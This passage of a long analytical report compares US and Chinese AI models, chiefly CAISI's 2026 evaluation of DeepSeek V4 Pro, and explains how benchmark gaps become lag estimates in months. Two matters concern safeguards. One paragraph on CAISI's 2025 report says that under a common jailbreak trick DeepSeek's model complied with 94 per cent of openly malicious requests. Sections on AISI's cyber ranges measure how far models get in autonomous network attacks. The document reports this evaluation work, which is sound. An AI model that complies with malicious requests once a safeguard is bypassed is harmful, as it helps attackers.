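The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. CAISI could test V4 Pro without DeepSeek's help because DeepSeek had published the weights. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloads Chinese open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and runs them on its own cloud servers.

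Unlike a buyer of Qwen4-Max, CAISI can therefore keep its tasks private and its copy of the model fixed. The vendor can't recognise CAISI's account and serve it a better model, and CAISI doesn't depend on a busy online service. DeepSeek did depend on such services when it tested its rivals, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has blank cells for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their services were overloaded. The report also leaves GPT-5.4 out of the long-document tests because so many queries failed.

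Not everyone can do this, though. V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each, so running it requires a server with several expensive AI chips. A tester can also set the model up badly and mistake the resulting errors for the model's own weaknesses.

CAISI has to test the closed American models through cloud services. For its July report on GLM-5.2, it used versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without some of the safeguards in the public versions, so that refusals would not lower the scores. An outsider with enough hardware can therefore check CAISI's scores for Chinese models more easily than those for American ones.

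### Nine benchmarks in five domains

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May. Its cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a practice system to find hidden text. For software engineering, CAISI used SWE-bench Verified and its own private benchmark, PortBench. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

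CAISI tested science with FrontierScience, which draws on olympiad and research problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. It tested mathematics with three sets of competition problems for school students. For abstract reasoning, it used ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. These puzzles came from a "semi-private" set, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps unpublished but a few third parties may have seen.

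In the agent tests, every model used the same scaffold, the ReAct agent in Inspect, a testing toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute. ReAct is a loop in which the model reasons about its next step, issues a command, reads the result and starts again. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task in PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 per task in SWE-bench Verified. The weighted total counts the model's output at 100 per cent, new input at 23 per cent, and all input, including repeats, at 2 per cent. For example, an agent would use 792,000 weighted tokens if it wrote 300,000 tokens and received 20 million, of which 400,000 were new and the rest were history repeated at each step.

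CAISI ran V4 Pro with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning. To rule out a faulty set-up, it repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got 90 per cent, where DeepSeek had reported 90.1. A serious mistake would probably have shown up in this score, since DeepSeek reported only 72.9 per cent with the model's reasoning switched off.

However, GPQA-Diamond involves no tools, so the match is weak evidence about the agent tests. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that some scaffolds pass the results of commands to the model as if a user had typed them, and that the model may then lose the benefit of its earlier reasoning. CAISI followed DeepSeek's advice on preserving that reasoning, which should have prevented the problem.

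| Per cent correct | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |
| *Natural sciences* | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| *Software engineering* | | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
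| PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| *Abstract reasoning* | | | | |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 | no score |
| *Cyber* | | | | |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 | 32 |

In mathematics and science, V4 Pro was at most six points behind GPT-5.5, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests. That is close to parity, but the mathematics tests are too easy to separate strong models. Each has 30 to 58 problems, and every model in the table scored at least 90 per cent.

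V4 Pro was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, and 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6. Chance can't account for the 34-point gap with GPT-5.5 on PortBench. CAISI's July report gives uncertainties of 5.4 points for V4 Pro's score and 2.6 for GPT-5.5's. If these are standard errors, as their size suggests, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is about 12 points.

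On the two software tests, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. Contamination may have narrowed the gap on SWE-bench Verified, whose answers are public, but PortBench may also be harder. Private tasks can't fully explain V4 Pro's weak results, because its largest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's technical report compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro wins 8 and loses 13, but 9 of the losses are by less than 2.5 points. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months before. On CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI based this comparison on a single ability score for each model, estimated from the model's results on individual tasks.

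*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months" on reasoning tests, rather than two. It also describes V4 Pro as slightly worse than the best closed models at agent work. On 30 coding tasks taken from DeepSeek's engineers, V4 Pro passed 67 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, passed 70 per cent. DeepSeek's written assessment is therefore closer to CAISI's than "two months against eight" suggests.

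DeepSeek's and CAISI's figures overlap on only two benchmarks. They agree on GPQA-Diamond, but on SWE-bench Verified DeepSeek reported 80.6 for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74 and 79. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. DeepSeek also used a simple scaffold, with a command line and a file editor, but allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. Test conditions may explain the disagreement on this benchmark, but the two assessments differ mostly because they used different tasks.

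It therefore matters how CAISI chose its benchmarks. The centre says it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. Readers have to take its word for this, and the suite had changed since its previous report on a Chinese model, in December 2025. CAISI kept only four of that report's eight benchmarks and added five, including all three on which V4 Pro did badly. Replacing old tests is reasonable, since several models had scored almost 90 per cent on one that CAISI dropped. The changes also haven't all hurt Chinese models. In July, CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been 33 points behind.

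CAISI was more selective in presenting its results than in testing. One of its charts shows benchmarks from DeepSeek's report beside benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The chart leaves out the mathematics results, which are in the full table. A reader who saw only the chart would get a worse impression of V4 Pro than the nine scores justify.

### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared what the models cost to run. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems.

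| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated (cached) input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

These prices help explain why the result depends on the task. V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but only a fifth as much for repeated input. An agent that keeps rereading its history would therefore be cheaper to run on V4 Pro, while a single question about a long document would be cheaper on GPT-5.4 mini.

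The weak point of this comparison is the filter, which excluded models by their price per token, although the aim was to compare the cost of finished tasks. The result therefore shows only that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than one small American model of similar ability, which CAISI rated at 749 Elo points to V4 Pro's 800. It doesn't establish that V4 Pro is cheaper than American models in general.

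CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved. This leaves out failed attempts, which customers still pay for. It is also more likely to exclude the hardest tasks, which often use the most tokens. Even with these limits, the finding favoured the Chinese model, and CAISI listed it among its main results.

### Objections to CAISI's result

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they can't check whether its tasks are fair, whether its hidden tests reject working programs, or whether its choice of programming languages suits some models better. The audit that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified found many faulty tests, and it was possible only because people could read the tasks. CAISI can reasonably reply that publishing PortBench would soon ruin it as a test. But it could still let a few outside researchers audit the tasks in confidence, or publish old tasks when it replaces them.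 In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark.

Brand and Lambert (2026) made a more technical criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a post in their newsletter on open models. They argued that three of the nine benchmarks, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, explain most of V4 Pro's low overall rating. CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five domains, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. With that weighting, V4 Pro's average score is 20 percentage points below GPT-5.5's, and the three benchmarks Brand and Lambert named account for nearly 18 of those points. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, the gap would be about 14 points. These averages are only a rough check, because CAISI's calculation uses the odds of solving each task instead of percentage points.

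The comparison with GPT-5 raises a similar doubt. On the four benchmarks that appear in both the V4 Pro evaluation and CAISI's December report, V4 Pro scored 3 to 11 points higher than GPT-5 did in December. If the conditions were similar, V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests for the two to match overall. CAISI's table of scores for V4 Pro has no column for GPT-5, so readers can't see which ones.

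Brand and Lambert also pointed out that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cyber test and estimated the rest statistically. CAISI's table does mark the score as an estimate. The July report states that its GPT-5.5 scores, which are essentially the same as those in the May report, come from a version without system-level safeguards. The version on sale might refuse some of the cyber tasks.

Other results make it unlikely that CAISI's estimate created V4 Pro's cyber gap in May, although the size of the gap is uncertain. On the same test, GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent against 71 for GPT-5.5, and CAISI did not need to estimate GLM-5.2's score. GLM-5.2 also scored 42 on PortBench, close to V4 Pro's 44. Concordia AI, working for DeepSeek, found that the August version of V4 Pro could help users find and exploit vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

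The scaffold is harder to defend. Brand and Lambert object that a simple loop with a command line gets less out of a model than programs such as Claude Code, which developers use in training. Their example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, which was rewritten in another programming language with a million changed lines. Benchmarks like PortBench would suggest that models still couldn't do such a job. Better elicitation would probably raise every model's score, though, and it isn't clear that V4 Pro would gain more than Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. The two writers also disagree about how close the best open models are to the closed ones, with Brand putting them closer than Lambert does.

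Finally, CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls on chips. A long Chinese lag makes those controls look successful. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The article also notes that the gap between the US and China is fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index but widening on CAISI's chart.

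The department's interest is a reason to look for a second measurement. Epoch AI, a research organisation outside government that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is slightly above that average and within the range. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

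### How officials have used CAISI's reports

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored higher on almost all of them, with its largest leads in software engineering and cyber tasks. The report also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Seven months later, V4 Pro usually cost less than American models of similar performance. Some of the largest differences in the report were in security. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

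NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted warnings from CAISI's own report that the measurements had known methodological limitations and that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general". Lutnick was right about the direction of the results, but he was much more certain than CAISI's evaluators.

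The December report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had no such quotation and was plainer in tone, as was the later V4 Pro evaluation. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its scores followed much the same pattern as V4 Pro's later did. It scored 93 per cent to GPT-5's 92 on one of the mathematics tests, but 40 to GPT-5's 74 on Cybench, an older cyber test. CAISI also wrote that the release signalled "growing depth" in China's AI sector.

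By then, the centre was losing some of its independence from the White House. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd responded to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He asked the administration to let the work continue and praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI did publish its GLM-5.2 report in July, and later tested Kimi K3 jointly with its British counterpart. But its director, Chris Fall, resigned that month after three months in the job (Bennet, 2026).

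By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

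If officials can decide whether to release a report after seeing it, the published results may be a biased selection, even when the list of benchmarks is fixed and every test is sound. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because an administration might want to hide a Chinese success or publicise it as a reason for action.

In early December, NIST's list of the centre's publications included new guidance documents, but the most recent test of a Chinese model on it was of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The list had no test of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max, so anyone who wants an outside comparison of those models has to rely on private testers.

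## How a gap in scores becomes a lag in months

CAISI derived its eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro from a record of which models had solved which tasks. It used that record to estimate an ability score for each model, then worked out when American models had reached V4 Pro's score. Other testers use other methods, and their estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the leaders range from about two months to ten.

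### Ability and difficulty

A student who gets half of a hard exam right may be better than one who gets 80 per cent of an easy exam right. Examiners deal with this using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI applies a simple version of it, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

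p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

This is the logistic function of the difference between ability and difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance is 73 per cent if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88 per cent if it is two units above.

Nobody can measure θ or δ directly, so software estimates them. It starts from guesses and adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted chances of success fit the recorded successes and failures as well as possible. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, though it reported nine benchmarks for V4 Pro.

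CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI calls these Elo scores, and on the usual Elo scale 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so 200 points multiply them by 3.16. On that scale, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds of success about 14 times V4 Pro's, or 12.5 times if 200 points exactly triple the odds.

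If GPT-5.5 solves a certain kind of task 90 per cent of the time, its odds of success are 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of about 0.64 to 1, or a 39 per cent chance. On easier and harder tasks, dividing by 14 produces very different gaps in success rate.

| GPT-5.5 succeeds (per cent) | V4 Pro succeeds (per cent) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
| 79 | 21.0 | 58.0 |
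| 90 | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| 99 | 87.5 | 11.5 |
| 99.8 | 97.2 | 2.6 |

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If a third of the tasks came from each of the 50, 90 and 99 per cent rows, GPT-5.5 would average 80 per cent and V4 Pro 44. Their actual PortBench scores were 78 and 44.

The formula fits other results less well. It gives each model a single ability score, so it predicts that the weaker of two models will do worse on every kind of task. V4 Pro scored the same as GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics tests but far below it on the cyber test, so its 800 points fall between the scores that each result alone would suggest.

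### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws one straight trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, about eight months. The direct comparison with GPT-5 gives the same lag.

The lag in months depends on how fast the leader's scores were rising. If American scores rise by 700 points a year, a gap of 460 points is a lag of 7.9 months. At 1,400 points a year, the same gap is a lag of 3.9 months, even though the Chinese model is just as far behind in ability.

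The true speed is hard to estimate. If GPT-5's score should be about 800 points, the American frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 650 a year. But 261 of those points came in the 77 days between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, a rate of more than 1,200 a year. Over a period that short, the rate depends mostly on which company happened to release a model.

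How long China will take to reach today's American level depends on how fast Chinese models improve, so a lag of eight months doesn't mean it will take eight months. The notes *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* give approximate values read off CAISI's chart, with DeepSeek R1 at about 150 points in January 2025 and V4 Pro at about 800. That is roughly 520 points a year, and at that rate a Chinese model would need between ten and eleven months to reach GPT-5.5's score. However, the notes describe the two countries' rates as similar, and values read by eye are too imprecise to settle whether they differ.

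If the leader speeds up, a steady lag in months can hide a growing gap in scores. An eight-month lag is 467 points, or 15 times the odds, when the leader gains 700 points a year, but 933 points, or more than 200 times the odds, when it gains 1,400. There are signs of such a speed-up. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, up from the leaders' 169 in October. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

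Some analysts skip the trend line and look for the first leading model that matched or beat the follower's score, which can give a much shorter lag. Suppose the best American models scored 100 in January and 140 in June, and a Chinese model scores 101 in July. The first American model to score at least 101 is the one from June, so the lag is one month. A straight line between the two American scores passes 101 within days of the January release, which makes the lag nearly six months. When the leaders improve in large jumps, the first-match method counts a follower that has only just passed the previous leader as matching the next one.

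CAISI's margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month at 700 points a year. The choice of tasks and how the date is read off affect the estimated lag far more.

### How a gap of 3 per cent can be a lag of eight months

Newspapers and surveys often give the gap as a percentage. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The article also cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

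These figures can't all come from the same measure. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May, two months after Stanford put it at 2.7 per cent. China Daily doesn't say what either figure is a percentage of.

If the percentages are shares of tasks solved, the last row of the table above shows that a small gap in scores can correspond to a long lag. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99.8 per cent of the time, V4 Pro would score only 2.6 points lower, even though CAISI translates the same difference in ability into a lag of eight months. This happens when a test is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of it, and CAISI's mathematics tests were close to that condition. Two models will also have similar scores on a very hard test if both fail nearly everything.

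Some leaderboards publish ratings instead, and a percentage difference between ratings means very little because the zero point is arbitrary. V4 Pro's rating of 800 is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would shrink to 4 per cent.

A larger percentage gap on one index can correspond to a shorter lag than a smaller gap on another. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60, a gap of 13 per cent. An interactive chart built on the same index, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts V4 Pro's lag at 2.2 months. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in the first months of the year. That is about 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score on that index, but Epoch AI puts the lag at four months.

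Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. A benchmark may show which of two models is better but not by how much. Measuring a lag as the time until another model first matches a score avoids part of this problem, because it requires only a ranking and dates. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change this lag, but it would change a percentage gap or a lag read from a straight trend line. This is a good reason to prefer months to percentages, although the ranking still depends on the tasks.

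### The British cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own estimate of the lag in cyberattack skills only in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months.

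One of the study's two parts consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks fall into four levels of difficulty. A technically minded beginner could do the 18 at the lowest level, while the 8 at the highest normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

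The other part uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into and move through alone. The range that AISI describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

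V4 Pro did worse than AISI's headline suggests. On "The Last Ones" it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new, so V4 Pro's lag on that range was at least seven months and probably longer. In *Import AI 465*, Clark also places V4 Pro slightly lower on the narrow tasks than AISI does, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag on those tasks five to eight months. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells the Claude models in this comparison.

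AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The number of completed steps also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't carry out a particular attack or because it lost track of a long task. The ranges had no active defenders.

AISI warns that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, which doesn't account for differences in price. At the developers' list prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, and AISI's estimate of the lag doesn't measure how far that would get them.

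The claim that the gap has narrowed is harder to check than the July results because the 2025 figures come from tests that AISI did not publish at the time. An earlier AISI survey, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, used other organisations' data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". On three new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months for the model and five for its weights. Freely available models had become a good deal more capable in the meantime, because closed models had made some of their largest jumps that spring.

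### Estimates from Epoch AI, METR and Artificial Analysis

Epoch AI's four-month lag is slightly longer than the three-month average it found in October 2025, when the gap was 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the new gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so converting points to months with that pair would give a lag twice as long as Epoch AI's.

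Scores for single models are also uncertain. In May, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Most models in the table have similarly lopsided intervals, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is shared and that comparisons between two models are more reliable than the separate intervals imply. Even so, a lag averaged over several models is more reliable than a lag for one.

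The lag is longer on a version of the index restricted to cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief* in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

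METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents do long tasks, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had time horizons similar to those of frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open AI models, has published a more recent estimate based on METR's data. Its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, and their horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Growing by a factor of 1.74 takes 0.8 doublings, which at 5.5 months each is 4.4 months. With a doubling time of three months, the same ratio would have meant a lag of 2.4 months.

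Mozilla's data on Chinese models may be thin. The forum writer louismegatron found no Chinese models in Time Horizon 1.1, the newer of METR's datasets. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR is also finding measurement more difficult. A set of tasks can't show how far one model leads another once both can do most of them.

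The shortest recent estimates use data from Artificial Analysis. Its Intelligence Index changes too often to support comparisons over several years, so the company also publishes a Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* describes the Progress Index as another estimate from item response theory. CAISI also uses that method, so the method can't explain why CAISI estimates a longer lag.

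*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index to find the first public closed model that had matched or beaten each important open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Among earlier models, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

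By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 93 days because Raschka was now counting to the current date instead of the date of the weights. Neither model had changed. Counting from Fable 5.1 to 23 October, when Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives a lag of 52 days. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company choosing a model today needs the 93-day figure, while the 52-day figure is a better measure of how fast Moonshot caught up.

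Extrapolating such figures is risky. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) drew a line through past lags on one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. The post warned that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture and repeated the exercise with 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. Raschka's figure for 3 December is a lag of 93 days.

### Why the estimates differ

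| Estimate | Models compared | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Simulated 32-step attack | Just under 7, and at least 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 | Three simulated attacks | 4 to 5 months |
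| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open with best closed models | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| METR, 2025 | DeepSeek models with the frontier | Length of software tasks | About half a year |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open with closed models | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 and 3.4 months |
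| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release of weights, 93 days on 3 December |

The lag estimates differ partly because they compare different Chinese models at different times. But the estimates for V4 Pro alone are 2.2, 5, at least 7 and 8 months, so most of the disagreement must have another cause.

The most likely reason the estimates differ is that they used different tasks. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. That helps explain CAISI's longer lag, since its suite included private tests. As with PortBench, the lag could be longer on private tests because the public ones are contaminated or because the private ones are harder. AISI's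 results suggest that the length of a task matters separately, since the lag was longer on the simulated attacks than on the narrow tasks, and both were AISI's own tests.

The measured gap also depends on the age of the tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides the period since 2022 into eras and measures the gap in each with the benchmarks that mattered then. A benchmark can't measure the gap between models that all pass it, as current models do with some old tests, or that all fail it, as models from 2023 would with current ones.

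For general ability, I would put little weight on any single figure in the table.

 Most of them fall between two and eight months, and the longer ones tend to come from private tests and long jobs.

### Open-weight does not mean Chinese

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but most of the other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons currently give similar results because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the Progress Index, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

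In 2024 the two comparisons would have given very different answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B kept the open-weight lag down to 71 days, but it is an American model, so that lag didn't measure how far behind China was. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. He estimated that the gap then shrank to two or three months, though both figures are rough judgements.

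A study of open-weight models can overstate how far China is behind, because it leaves out closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. The omission makes little difference as long as the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher, as it does on the Artificial Analysis index. It would matter if Alibaba's next closed model took the Chinese lead.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Nearly all these estimates date a model from its release, which may be months after the company finished training it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between finished models equals the lag between releases, plus the time the American company held its model back, minus the time the Chinese company did. For example, if Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for 60 days and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro back for 15, the lag of 64 days between releases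 would become 109 days between finished models. These holding times are invented, since neither company publishes them.

A forum discussion from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, starts by comparing two releases. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than Opus 4.6 from February, which suggests a lag of about two months. A reply argues that the true gap was nearer six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If those dates are right, two months is too low, but six months is a guess, because Kimi K2.6 had not matched Mythos and nobody knew when a Chinese model would.

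Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software against attack. Limited releases like this let outside testers measure some models that the public can't buy. In a July study, AISI described Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. In September, five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". But on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points below Mythos Preview. Counting from February instead of the April announcement would add about two months to the lag of any model that does match Mythos Preview.

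Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and no outside tester has reported on them. Public release dates are what matter to a company choosing what to buy, or to a defender wondering when attackers will have a given ability without safeguards. A government that wants to know which country's laboratories are ahead needs to know when training finished, and it mostly has to rely on what the laboratories say about that.

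## Whether parity on one ability carries over to others

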